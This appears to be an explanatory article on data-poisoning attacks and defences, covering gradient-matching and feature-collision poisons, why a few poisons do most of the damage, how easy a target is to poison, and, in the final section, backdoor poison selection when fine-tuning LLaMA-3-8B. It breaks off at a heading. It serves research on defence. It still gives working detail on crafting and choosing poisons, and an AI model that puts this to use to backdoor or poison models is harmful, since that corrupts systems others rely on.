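# Robust training against data poisoning: why some poisons do more damage than others, and how training on selected data limits them

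## How can a few altered training examples change what a model does?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some training examples or adds new ones, and someone else then trains a model on them. Each altered or added example is a *poison*, and all the poisons in one attack form a *poison set*. The idea predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces the first known case to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

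Attackers can poison training data because developers scrape large datasets from the web or collect them from users, and nobody can check every item. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which 28 industry organisations feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. Some poisons do much more harm than others. A few examples in a poison set may account for the attack's whole effect, and some defences exploit this by training only on examples that look harmless. Why that can work depends on how a single example affects a model.

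### How one example moves a decision boundary

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the output for an example lies from the example's label. Gradient descent lowers the total loss $\mathcal{L}$ in small steps. At each step the training program works out in which direction the loss rises fastest, the gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$, and moves the parameters $\theta$ a little way in the opposite direction:

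$$\theta_{\tau+1} = \theta_\tau - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ counts the steps and the learning rate $\eta$ sets their size. Since the total loss is a sum over training examples, so is each step. Each example contributes its own *example gradient*, the direction and size of the parameter change based on that example alone, and a poison works by contributing a misleading gradient.

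A toy classifier tells frogs from airplanes by two features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, computed from each picture. Its score is $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2$; a positive score means frog and a negative score means airplane. The model's probability of "frog" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. With the standard loss for this kind of model, a training step on a picture labelled "frog" adds $0.1(1-p)$ times its features to the weights, and a step on a picture labelled "airplane" subtracts $0.1p$ times its features, where 0.1 is the learning rate.

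The training set holds six frogs with features (2, 0) and five airplanes with features (−2, 0), and training has so far produced the weights (1, 0). The attacker's target is an airplane outside the training set with the unusual features (−1, 3). It scores −1, so the model correctly classifies it as an airplane. The attacker alters one of the six frogs. It still looks like a frog and keeps the label "frog", but its features are now (−1, 3), the same as the target's.

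At the next step the retouched frog has $p = 0.27$, and it pushes the weights by 0.73 × (−1, 3), or (−0.73, 2.19). The ten untouched pictures together push by (2.38, 0). Adding the two and multiplying by 0.1 gives new weights of about (1.17, 0.22). Two more steps finish the job:

| Step | Weights | Score of the target | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.00, 0.00) | −1.00 | airplane |
| 1 | (1.17, 0.22) | −0.51 | airplane |
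| 2 | (1.28, 0.41) | −0.06 | airplane |
| 3 | (1.37, 0.56) | +0.31 | frog |

The decision boundary has turned by about 22 degrees, and the target now lies on the frogs' side. The model still classifies the ten ordinary pictures correctly, with more confidence than before, so checking its accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal the poisoning. Nothing counteracted the poison because the other pictures all have a zero in the second feature and so don't affect how the model uses it. The poison changed the model exactly as the target itself would have if someone had added it to the training set with the label "frog". Much of the research on targeted attacks is about approximating this effect when the attacker can change only pixels.

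Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did the same thing with real photographs. They took a network already trained on other images, froze all of it except the last layer, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 900 pictures of each, plus one poison. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the network misclassified every one, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong class. Accuracy on other test pictures fell by 0.2% on average. The boundary turned by an average of 23 degrees, and its closeness to the toy example's 22 degrees is a coincidence. They explain that this particular task was so easy because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights for 1,801 training examples, enough to fit every label, including the poison's.

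### What the attacker is after

*Indiscriminate* poisoning, also known as an availability attack, makes the whole model worse. In an early case that NIST describes, an attacker trained a spam filter on spam padded with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter started to reject legitimate mail. Operators can usually catch such damage by watching the model's accuracy.

A *targeted attack* leaves accuracy almost unchanged. The attacker picks a test input in advance and wants the trained model to give it a particular wrong label, without altering the input. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a security system that classifies luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to be classified as safe, and the system appears to work perfectly until that bag arrives.

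In a *backdoor attack*, the attacker chooses a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, and the model gives the attacker's label whenever an input contains it. The attacker must also alter the input at the time of use, but need not know beforehand which input it will be. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up on defences, stresses that a defender can measure the accuracy lost to indiscriminate poisoning and adjust the training, but has no real way to notice a targeted or backdoor attack.

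An attacker who controls the labels can carry out a targeted attack simply by adding the target to the training data with the wrong label, which the model then memorises. But a person who checks the data may notice the wrong label, and attackers often do not control the labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus engines or other outside processes label it. Research on targeted attacks has therefore concentrated on *clean-label* poisons, whose labels look correct to a person.

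*NT-ML* (2025) describes both forms of backdoor attack. A mislabelled backdoor puts the trigger on pictures of any class and changes their labels to the attacker's class, while a clean-label backdoor puts it only on pictures already in that class. The clean-label form is harder to spot but succeeds less often. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined poisons from several supposedly clean-label attacks and found that some were visibly altered, including a cat that was no longer recognisable.

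### What the attacker knows and controls

Any claim about an attack or a defence assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can know and do. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, use a near-worst case that is common in work on defences. The attacker knows the network's architecture, the training procedure and the defence. If training starts from a pretrained network, the attacker also knows its parameters. The attacker cannot interfere with training, choose the random starting values of the weights or choose which examples are processed together. The defender does not know the target or the trigger and has no separate data known to be clean.

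Other papers assume the attacker knows more or less than this. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows the parameter values at every step of training. In *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), the attacker doesn't even know the model's architecture and has to prepare the poisons on a stand-in network.

Two budgets limit what the attacker can change. The *poison budget* is the number or share of training examples the attacker controls. The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes, and the usual poison budget is 1% of these, or 500 images. The *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change allowed in each example. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the usual limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about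 3% of the range.

An attack's success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. In 40-epoch training runs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), Yang and colleagues measured a 25% success rate for a leading targeted attack at 8/255 and 90% at 16/255, although the second figure comes from 20 poisoned datasets and the first from 100. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison budget (the share of training examples that are poisoned) at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend, so the same percentage of poisons can have different effects in datasets of different sizes.

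### The attacker's problem, on two levels

Within these limits the attacker of a targeted attack wants to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta(\delta)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i;\, \theta\big)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the target, $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the wrong label the attacker wants for it, and $\delta_i$ is the alteration to training example $i$. The alteration is zero for every example outside the poison set and never larger than $\varepsilon$. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training on the poisoned data. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, which is for the trained model to have a low loss on the target with the wrong label. The victim's optimisation is nested inside the attacker's, and the attacker can influence it only through $\delta$.

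Solving this exactly for a deep network would require tracing the effect of every pixel change through the entire training run, which is infeasible. MetaPoison, an earlier attack, traced the effects through a few training steps at a time and succeeded against networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues estimated that it required as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training.

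Their own shortcut starts from the observation in the toy example. The attacker may not insert the mislabelled target, but can try to make the poisons push the model the way the mislabelled target would have:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta_i, y_i;\theta)$$

The left side is the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and the right side is the average gradient over the $P$ poisons. If the two match at every $\theta$ that the model passes through during training, each step the victim takes that lowers the loss on the poisons also unknowingly lowers the attacker's loss on the target. The condition constrains only the average, so some poisons can contribute much more than others.

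Matching the gradient of the training loss to that of the attacker's loss exactly is too difficult, because gradients grow and shrink by large factors during training. Geiping and colleagues instead match only their directions, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. They prove that if the directions are similar enough and the training steps are small enough, every step lowers the attacker's loss. The proof assumes that the similarity lasts through training, which may not hold because the attacker has tuned the poisons at only one setting of the parameters, that of a network trained on clean data. Measurements suggest that it lasts well enough in practice. In a poisoned ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, the similarity stayed positive throughout training. When the same network was trained on clean data, the similarity turned negative after the opening phase, so ordinary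 training worked against the attacker.

### Four attacks

*Feature Collision*, the attack of Shafahi and colleagues, works on features, the numbers that reach a network's last layer. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture, called the base picture, from the class that the model should assign to the target, and alters it to make the poison. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the poison must stay close to the base picture in pixels, so that a person still gives it the base picture's label, and its features must match the target's. The retouched frog in the toy example is a perfect feature collision.

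A poison that collides with the target in one network may not do so in another, because two networks compute different features from the same picture. A later attack, Convex Polytope, surrounds the target with several poisons. If a straight boundary leaves all the poisons on one side, everything between them, including the target, must be on that side too. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) illustrates this with a ring of poisoned frogs around an airplane. When the boundary shifts to include the frogs, it also includes the airplane.

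*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) refines Convex Polytope, whose objective is met once the target is just inside the ring. The target therefore tends to end up near the edge, where a slightly different network may leave it outside. Bullseye Polytope instead tries to make the average of the poisons' features match the target's, which puts the target near the centre. This raised success rates by an average of 7.44% when the victim trained only the last layer and 26.75% when the victim trained all layers, and it took less than a tenth of the computing time.

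*Gradient Matching*, the attack in *Witches' Brew*, applies the gradient condition to the parameters of every layer. It works much better than two other objectives when the victim trains a network from scratch. When Geiping and colleagues tested all three with the same procedure on a ResNet-18 at 16/255, Gradient Matching succeeded in 90% of cases, the Bullseye Polytope objective in 3.75% and the Feature Collision objective in 1.25%. Gradient Matching also worked on ImageNet, which has over a million training images, succeeding 80% of the time at 8/255 with 0.05% of the images poisoned.

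*Sleeper Agent*, by Souri and colleagues, applies gradient matching to backdoors. The attacker's loss averages over many images of one class with the trigger patch added, rather than using a single target. The images might be dogs that the attacker wants classified as cats. The poisons imitate the gradient of this loss but do not contain the patch, so nobody inspecting the training data will see it. On CIFAR-10, 500 poisons made the model misclassify 85% of patched test images as the attacker wanted; 100 poisons achieved 50%, and 50 poisons 25%. With 500 poisons, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.31% to 92.16%. These results are for a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

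### Which layers the victim trains

The figures above are *attack success rates*, which are measured differently for targeted and backdoor attacks. In a targeted attack, one trial consists of one target, one poison set and one or more freshly trained models. The rate is the share of attempts in which the target receives the label the attacker chose, so any other wrong label counts as a failure. For a backdoor attack, the rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. An 80% rate can therefore mean that a backdoor works on 80% of triggered inputs in every model, or that a targeted attack always works on 80 targets out of 100 and never on the rest.

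The rate depends most on how much of the network the victim trains on the poisoned data. When *training from scratch*, the victim starts from random weights and trains the whole network on that data. In *transfer learning*, as the term is used here, the victim takes a network trained elsewhere, freezes it and trains only a new last layer on its features. In *fine-tuning*, the victim also starts from a network trained elsewhere but adjusts all its layers.

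Schwarzschild and colleagues built a standard test to compare attacks on equal terms. It allows changes of at most 8/255 and averages over 100 trials with random targets. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | Only last layer trained, attacker has the network | Only last layer trained, network unknown to attacker | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
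| Gradient Matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The poison budget was 1% of the images in both settings, or 25 of 2,500 for the last-layer columns and 500 of 50,000 for training from scratch. The 26% is an average over three architectures. Yang and colleagues measured 45% against ResNet-18 alone.

Training only the last layer helps the attacker because the features stay fixed, so the attacker can compute a poison's features in advance and know they will be the same when training ends. The gradient condition also becomes much easier to meet. In the last layer, an example's gradient is proportional to its features, as in the toy example, so a poison that matches the target's features also matches its gradient. When the network is trained from scratch, the poisons have to match a gradient with an entry for every parameter, and keep matching it as those parameters change from a random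 start that the attacker cannot predict.

Shafahi and colleagues found that a single poison failed when they let all layers train. The network adjusted its early layers until the poisoned frog had the features of a frog again, and the target's features stayed close to those of the airplanes. On a bird-and-dog task, they needed around 50 poisons, each made from a different picture and blended with a faint copy of the target, to reach a success rate of about 60%. Even these poisons hardly moved the decision boundary, but they changed the features the network computed, which put the target on the wrong side.

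Fine-tuning is not much safer than transfer learning if the attacker knows the starting network. Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 80% for Bullseye Polytope when all layers were trained and 86% when only the last layer was. The attacker's knowledge matters more, since Bullseye Polytope fell from 85% to 8.5% against networks the attacker had not seen (middle column of the table). The ranking of attacks can also change. Bullseye Polytope was designed for transfer learning, but on TinyImageNet, a larger and more varied set of images, it reached 44% against models trained from scratch, compared with 32% for Gradient Matching.

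The high success rates in the original papers also may not hold under other conditions. When Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced the original set-up for the Feature Collision attack, it succeeded 92% of the time. When they retrained with a more common optimiser and with randomly cropped and flipped images, as most practitioners would, the rate fell to 51%. In a separate test, they mirrored the target image left to right before showing it to the poisoned model, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time.

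## Why do only some poisoned images do the damage?

To make a poison set for Gradient Matching, an attacker picks random base images from the class that the model should wrongly assign to the target. The attack program alters these images together and measures only how closely the direction of their summed gradient matches that of the target's gradient, without checking whether each image contributes. Yang and colleagues found that in one common setting, more than nine-tenths of the poisons were unnecessary.

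### Forty poisons out of 500

The researchers call a subset of poisons effective if the attack succeeds when the victim trains on that subset without the other poisons, and fails when the victim trains on the others without that subset. They looked for the smallest such subset among 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. It contained 40 images (8%) for Gradient Matching against a network trained from scratch, and about 450 (90%) for Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning.

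They say only that they searched by trying different combinations of poisons. There are about $10^{59}$ ways to choose 40 images out of 500, so they can have tried only a tiny fraction, and a smaller subset might also have worked. They don't report how they picked the combinations, how many targets they covered or how often they retrained the network on each subset. Retraining matters because Gradient Matching, at the usual perturbation budget, fails more than half the time even with all 500 poisons. If a network trained on some subset classifies the target correctly, the missing poisons may be the reason, or the network may have started from random weights that didn't suit the attack. The 8% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how large a subset the attack needs.

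The two conditions can also conflict. If any 40 of the 500 poisons would be enough, the smallest sufficient subset has 40 members, but the attack still succeeds with the 460 that remain after its removal. The definition only works if the poisons are unequal, as they seem to be when the victim trains from scratch. It fits the transfer-learning figure less well. If the smallest sufficient subset were literally 90% of the poisons, or 450, then 400 well-made poisons would be too few, whereas Shafahi and colleagues needed only one in their much smaller dog-and-fish task. The 90% may instead be the share of poisons whose gradients came close to the target's, since Yang and colleagues explain the figure that way.

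The two percentages also come from different attacks, so the contrast between them does not isolate the effect of training more layers.

### Where a small change is enough

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between poisons to the base pictures. They make the argument in words, but a simple bound makes it more concrete. Let $g(x)$ be the example gradient of a base picture $x$ with its own label, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target with the attacker's label. An alteration $\delta$ of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value can move the picture's gradient only so far:

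$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\| \;\le\; K\varepsilon$$

Here $K$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes with the pixels anywhere within the attacker's limit. To reach $g_t$, the attacker needs $K\varepsilon$ to be at least as large as the starting distance $\|g_t-g(x)\|$. Every picture gets the same $\varepsilon$, so a picture's $K$ limits how far its gradient can move. If the loss changes smoothly around a picture, $K$ is small and the attacker reaches the limit with the gradient still far from the target's. If the loss bends sharply nearby, a few small pixel changes can change the gradient a lot. A large $K$ doesn't guarantee success, because the gradient also has to move toward $g_t$.

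The number of values the attacker has to match also matters. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 numbers. If a ResNet-18 is trained from scratch, the attacker has to match a gradient with about 11 million entries, whereas in transfer learning the attacker mainly has to match the 512 features that reach the last layer. Yang and colleagues say this is why so many more poisons are effective in transfer learning. The count is only suggestive, because an approximate match in direction is enough for the attack.

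Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, looked at the surroundings of individual pictures directly. They define a matching loss for a single poison:

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta),\ \nabla\mathcal{L}(x_i+\delta,y_i;\theta)\big)$$

The gradient mismatch is 0 when the poison's gradient points the same way as the target's, 1 when the two are perpendicular and 2 when they are opposed. The researchers plotted this mismatch as they varied the alteration $\delta$ along two random directions. Around some images the plot had deep valleys, where a permitted alteration aligned the two gradients, and around others it had none. The image's own training loss was higher at the bottom of a valley than at the points around it. When they plotted the loss around all the poisons together, they found a sharp local region of high loss, which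 they attribute to the effective poisons.

These plots illustrate the explanation more than they test it. Liu and colleagues do not count how many pictures have valleys, so we cannot compare their result with the 8%. Each plot also shows only two directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so a picture with no valley on one plot may have one in other directions.

If a poison works only at the bottom of a narrow valley in the loss, small changes to the finished picture should ruin it. Liu and colleagues found that the network's output varied a great deal among images very close to the poisons. When they added random noise to every training picture, the success rate of Gradient Matching fell from 75% to between 0% and 5%, depending on the kind of noise. But they set the noise at 32/255, twice the attacker's limit of 16/255 in that test, and noise that strong might overwhelm the attacker's alterations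 whatever the shape of the loss. Finished poisons also still work after some kinds of change, because Geiping and colleagues randomly shift, crop and flip each one while optimising it.

### Poisons that never leave their class

In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) found a similar division with a different measure. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network at various depths. For each picture, the researchers recorded the mean and variance of every channel at each of these layers. This list of numbers, which they call a characteristic vector, summarises how the network processes the picture from early layers to late ones.

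One experiment used transfer learning, with a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10. Each of three attacks made 200 poisons from pictures of ships, with frogs as targets, and these were compared with 200 unaltered ships. The "real poisons", those that poisoned the model, had feature vectors like those of frogs. The feature vectors of the failed poisons, which had no effect on the trained model, overlapped with those of the clean ships. This would be expected if the attack had used up its perturbation budget on the failed poisons without much changing how the network processed them.

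In transfer learning, many Feature Collision poisons failed, while almost all the Gradient Matching poisons were effective. The Gradient Matching result makes the contrast between 8% and 90% more convincing, because the same attack produces few effective poisons against a network trained from scratch. The Feature Collision failures show that transfer learning alone does not make every poison effective.

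De Gaspari and colleagues do not explain how they decided that a single poison had failed. They may have tested poisons individually, or they may have counted every poison in an unsuccessful set as a failure. In the second case, their plots would show how successful sets differ from unsuccessful ones, rather than how poisons within one set differ from each other.

### Drifting apart during training

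According to Yang and colleagues, the gradients of effective and ineffective poisons change differently as the victim's network trains. The gradients of effective poisons move away from those of their class and towards the target's. Each effective poison starts from a different base picture and its gradient takes its own path, so on the way that gradient resembles neither those of the other effective poisons nor those of the clean pictures in its class. The attack has also pushed the gradients of ineffective poisons a little way towards the target's, but they stay among those of their class, and the shared push makes them more like one another.

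Yang and colleagues' measurements agree with this. The effective poisons' gradients became more similar to the target's during training. After a few epochs, and before the network began to misclassify the target, they had become very different from each other. Yang and colleagues also sorted the pictures in each class into groups around *medoids*, real pictures chosen to represent those with the most similar gradients. By epoch 10 of a 200-epoch run from scratch, most of the effective poisons were alone in their groups, and most of the rest were by epoch 20. Clean pictures formed larger groups as training went on. In transfer learning with Bullseye Polytope, the poisons became isolated in the first two epochs. The defence repeatedly drops pictures that are alone in their group.

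A simpler defence would drop the pictures with the highest loss or the lowest confidence. In real training sets, this could also remove clean pictures that are blurred, cropped or otherwise unusual, because they have a high loss too. It would have worked in the toy example of the frogs and airplanes, where the ordinary frogs are all identical and so are the airplanes. At the start, the retouched frog had a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.13 for an ordinary frog.

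Yang and colleagues tried both filters, dropping pictures with a confidence below 0.25 or 0.5, or with a loss above 1 or 2. To remove the same share of effective poisons, these filters had to discard many more clean pictures than the researchers' own method did. In their conference slides, they describe the shares of clean pictures and effective poisons lost as equal, which would make the filters no better than dropping pictures at random. Plots of the network's features show why a single cut-off does badly, since effective poisons lay inside their own class, inside the target's class or on the border between classes at different moments in training.

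A picture can have an ordinary loss but an isolated gradient because the loss depends on less information. The loss on a frog picture depends only on the probability that the network assigns to "frog", so two pictures that both get 60% have the same loss. But their gradients differ if one has the remaining 40% on "airplane" and the other has it spread over "cat" and "deer". To save time, Yang and colleagues compare gradients only at the network's last layer, where the differences between pictures with the same label all come from the ten predicted probabilities. In practice, a picture with an isolated gradient is therefore one with an unusual pattern of probabilities for its class.

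This also resolves an apparent conflict with Liu and colleagues, who found that effective poisons create regions of high loss. That loss is high compared with the loss of nearby alterations of the same picture, but it can still be lower than the loss of many clean pictures in the dataset.

For some backdoor attacks, a picture's loss before the attacker alters it helps to identify the most useful pictures to poison. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes work by Gao and colleagues, who put the trigger on pictures that were hard for a clean model to classify, as measured by high loss, large gradients or how often the model went from classifying a picture correctly to misclassifying it during training. If a picture is hard to classify by its content, the model tends to rely on the trigger instead. Such an attack doesn't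 need to match the gradient of a particular target, so the explanation based on sharp loss doesn't apply to it.

### Does matching require isolation?

Effective poisons can be both close to the target in gradient and far from one another only if "close" is fairly loose, since two gradients that are both very close to a third must be close to each other. The attack allows this looseness because its matching condition applies to the poisons' average gradient.

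Suppose that each of 40 poisons has a gradient whose cosine with the target's is 0.3, an angle of 73 degrees, and that the rest of each gradient is unrelated to the others. Any two poisons then have a cosine of only 0.3², or 0.09, which makes them almost perpendicular. In the average, the unrelated parts largely cancel. For $P$ gradients of equal length, each with a cosine of $c$ to the target's, the cosine between their average and the target's gradient is

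$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c^2)/P}}$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $P = 40$, this comes to 0.89, an angle of 27 degrees. Together, forty poisons can approximate the target quite well even if each one points mostly in another direction.

The same average could also come from poisons that are not isolated. If all 40 had a cosine of 0.89 with the target's gradient, any two of them would have a cosine of about 0.6 or more with each other, so they would form a tight group. The matching condition also does not require a small number of effective poisons. If 500 very weak poisons each had a cosine of 0.05 with the target's gradient, their average would have a cosine of 0.75, while the average of any 40 of them would reach only 0.30. A defender would then have no small subset to find. The 8% figure and the isolation are therefore observations about particular attacks and do not follow from the matching condition.

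In the plots by De Gaspari and colleagues, real Gradient Matching poisons clustered almost exactly on top of the frogs, while Feature Collision poisons were more scattered. This is a reason not to expect poisons to be isolated in every setting or by every measure. Feature Collision in transfer learning is an especially clear case in theory, because if every poison had exactly the target's features, all their last-layer gradients would point in the same direction. The plots do not directly contradict Yang and colleagues, because characteristic vectors are not gradients and flattening many dimensions onto a page can hide distances.

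Calling individual poisons effective also assumes that each one's effect is roughly independent of the others. That assumption fails at least for text, where *Pick Your Poison* (2026) found that combining individually strong examples does not necessarily produce a strong poison set.

### Easy and hard targets

The same attack can succeed every time against one target and almost never against another. *MetaPoison* (2020) tested every pairing of CIFAR-10 classes, using ten trained networks per pairing, a tenth of the usual training set and a poison budget of 10%. Poisoning was possible for every pair, but trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest.

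In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, a revision of a 2025 paper, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on individual pictures. They took the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set and used Gradient Matching, with a poison budget of 1%, to try to make networks misclassify each airplane as each of the nine other classes. They trained eight networks for each of the 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the attacks succeeded in all eight networks and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time. Fewer than a quarter lay in between. When they later compared all ten classes, airplanes were the hardest targets and trucks were fairly easy, so the ranking of classes in *MetaPoison* doesn't hold for every attack and set-up.

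Their explanation for the differences is that a target is easy to poison if clean networks already find it hard to classify. Such a picture lies near a decision boundary, and a small shift takes it across. To measure this without running an attack, they train $M$ networks on clean data for $N$ epochs each, record what each network predicts for the target after every epoch and count the correct predictions:

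$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M\times N}$$

Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for a picture over all of training. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per picture. For pictures without a known label, a variant counts the most frequent prediction instead of the correct one.

They then attacked the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class, in 72,000 runs altogether. For airplanes, Gradient Matching succeeded 47.28% of the time against the high-EPA pictures and 93.83% against the low-EPA ones. The attack worked 22% of the time on one car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% on another with 0.6775 and 99% on a third with 0.0275.

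Clean networks almost always misclassify that last car, which is a problem for the comparison. If a clean network already gives a picture the label the attacker wants, the attack counts as a success even if it had no effect. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such combinations of target and wrong class among 9,000 and excluded them from a later analysis, but they do not describe excluding them from this one. Some of the gap may therefore come from mistakes that clean networks also make.

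Their transfer-learning test doesn't have this weakness, because they used only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. The attacks still succeeded far more often against low-EPA targets. Feature Collision succeeded against 28.4% of low-EPA targets and 1.2% of high-EPA targets, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded against 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively.

EPA is also a weaker guide for ordinary targets than comparing the two extremes suggests. Among 200 airplanes chosen at random, the correlation between EPA and the success of Gradient Matching was only −0.144, so EPA accounted for about 2% of the variation in success. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and EPA accounted for about 26%.

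A network's predictions throughout training give information about how easy a picture is to attack that the finished network's confidence doesn't. In a test that tried to turn airplanes into birds, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a group of targets with an average EPA of 0.9955 and a final confidence of 0.9985. It succeeded 91% of the time on another group with an average EPA of 0.92 and a final confidence of 0.9999. The network had taken longer to learn the pictures in the second group, or had learned them less steadily, and they were easier to attack even though the finished network was just as sure of them.

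On TinyImageNet, EPA failed to predict which targets were easier to poison. For two choices of wrong class, Gradient Matching succeeded against 66% and 78% of the high-EPA targets but 25% and 53% of the low-EPA ones, the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images, 500 per class, which they say left the networks underfitted and their predictions noisy. If they are right, EPA is least reliable on large and varied datasets where models learn each class poorly.

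### How far the model has to move

EPA gives each target a single score, but a ship may be easy to turn into an airplane and hard to turn into a frog. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how far the model's parameters would have to move to produce a particular wrong label. They start from a clean model with parameters $\theta_c$, calculate the gradient for the target with the attacker's label and find the smallest single step along it that changes the prediction:

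$$d=\min\{\eta>0:\ f\big(x_t;\ \theta_c-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_t,y_{\text{adv}};\theta_c)\big)=y_{\text{adv}}\}$$

In the toy example, the target with features (−1, 3) needs a step of 0.14 to be classified as a frog. An ordinary airplane with features (−2, 0) needs 0.57, about four times as much. The measure is calculated as if the attacker could insert the target with the wrong label, so it doesn't account for how hard it is to make poisons that imitate this. But it requires only a trained model, and computing all nine distances for a CIFAR-10 picture takes 1.3 seconds.

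Xu and colleagues also estimate the smallest number of poisons that could keep the model at the new parameters. The clean data pull the model back towards its old behaviour, and the poisons have to cancel that pull. The estimate is a lower bound from earlier theoretical work, calculated by dividing a measure of the pull by a constant that depends on the number of classes. An attack with fewer poisons cannot hold the model there, but one with more may also fail. The average bounds were between about 0.04% and 0.34% of the training data, well below the 1% they poisoned.

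For each class of target, they compared the wrong class that was easiest to induce with the one that was hardest. For ships, the average distance was 0.085 for the easiest class and 0.119 for the hardest, and attacks succeeded 93% and 67% of the time. Distance put the two classes in the right order for all ten target classes except cats and horses, and the budget bound did so for all except dogs and horses. But the differences were mostly smaller than the spread among pictures of one class, so either measure can easily be wrong about a particular target. Within groups of targets with similar EPA, both measures still separated easy attacks from hard ones better than EPA did.

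### What an average hides

Differences between targets show up most clearly when the attacker has few poisons. Xu and colleagues attacked pictures of dogs, which are generally easy targets, with smaller and smaller budgets:

| Poison budget | Success on high-EPA dogs | Success on low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (500 images) | 96% | 99% |
| 0.75% (375) | 96% | 100% |
| 0.5% (250) | 74% | 96% |
| 0.25% (125) | 59% | 95% |
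| 0.1% (50) | 26% | 66% |

At 1% the two groups look the same, but at 0.1% the attack is two and a half times as likely to work on the low-EPA dogs. In another test, with ten targets in each group, 50 poisons succeeded 70% of the time against the easiest targets. Against the hardest targets, 750 poisons also succeeded 70% of the time, and using 2,500 raised that only to 72.5%.

The 8% may partly reflect how few poisons an easy target needs. If 50 are usually enough for such a target, it isn't surprising that 40 out of 500 can make an attack succeed. That would not explain why the other 460 fail without those 40, which is the more informative part of the definition. Yang and colleagues give one percentage for each setting and do not say how it varies between targets.

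Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because an average over random targets makes attacks look stronger than they are. That is a sensible standard for claims about an attack's power, but whether it also describes the danger depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. An attacker who needs one particular bag to pass a luggage scanner has to use the image of that bag, which may be a hard target. If any of a thousand bags would do, the attacker can measure all of them on a clean model and pick the easiest, so the average understates the attacker's chance of success.

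Averages can mislead about defences in the same way. If a defence lowers an attack's average success rate across 100 random targets to 1%, the attack may have a small chance against many of them, or it may still succeed every time against one.

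## Does the choice of poisons matter in language models?

An attack's average success rate can also hide how much its success depends on which poisons the attacker uses. Researchers who test backdoor attacks on language models usually fix the number of poisons and draw them at random from a pool of candidates. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed and colleagues tested how much the draw matters. They kept the same model (LLaMA-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters), clean data, trigger and number of poisons. Across three backdoors, success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisons were drawn.

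These backdoors enter during fine-tuning, after a language model has already learned from a huge body of text (pretraining). The fine-tuning data are pairs of prompts and responses. In the main tests, the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Each poison pairs a prompt containing the trigger with the response the attacker wants. All the candidates for one backdoor have the same trigger and response, so they differ only in the ordinary prompt around the trigger. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose nine poisons from 900 candidates, and the only sure way to find out how well a set works is to fine-tune a model on it.

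### Scoring examples one at a time

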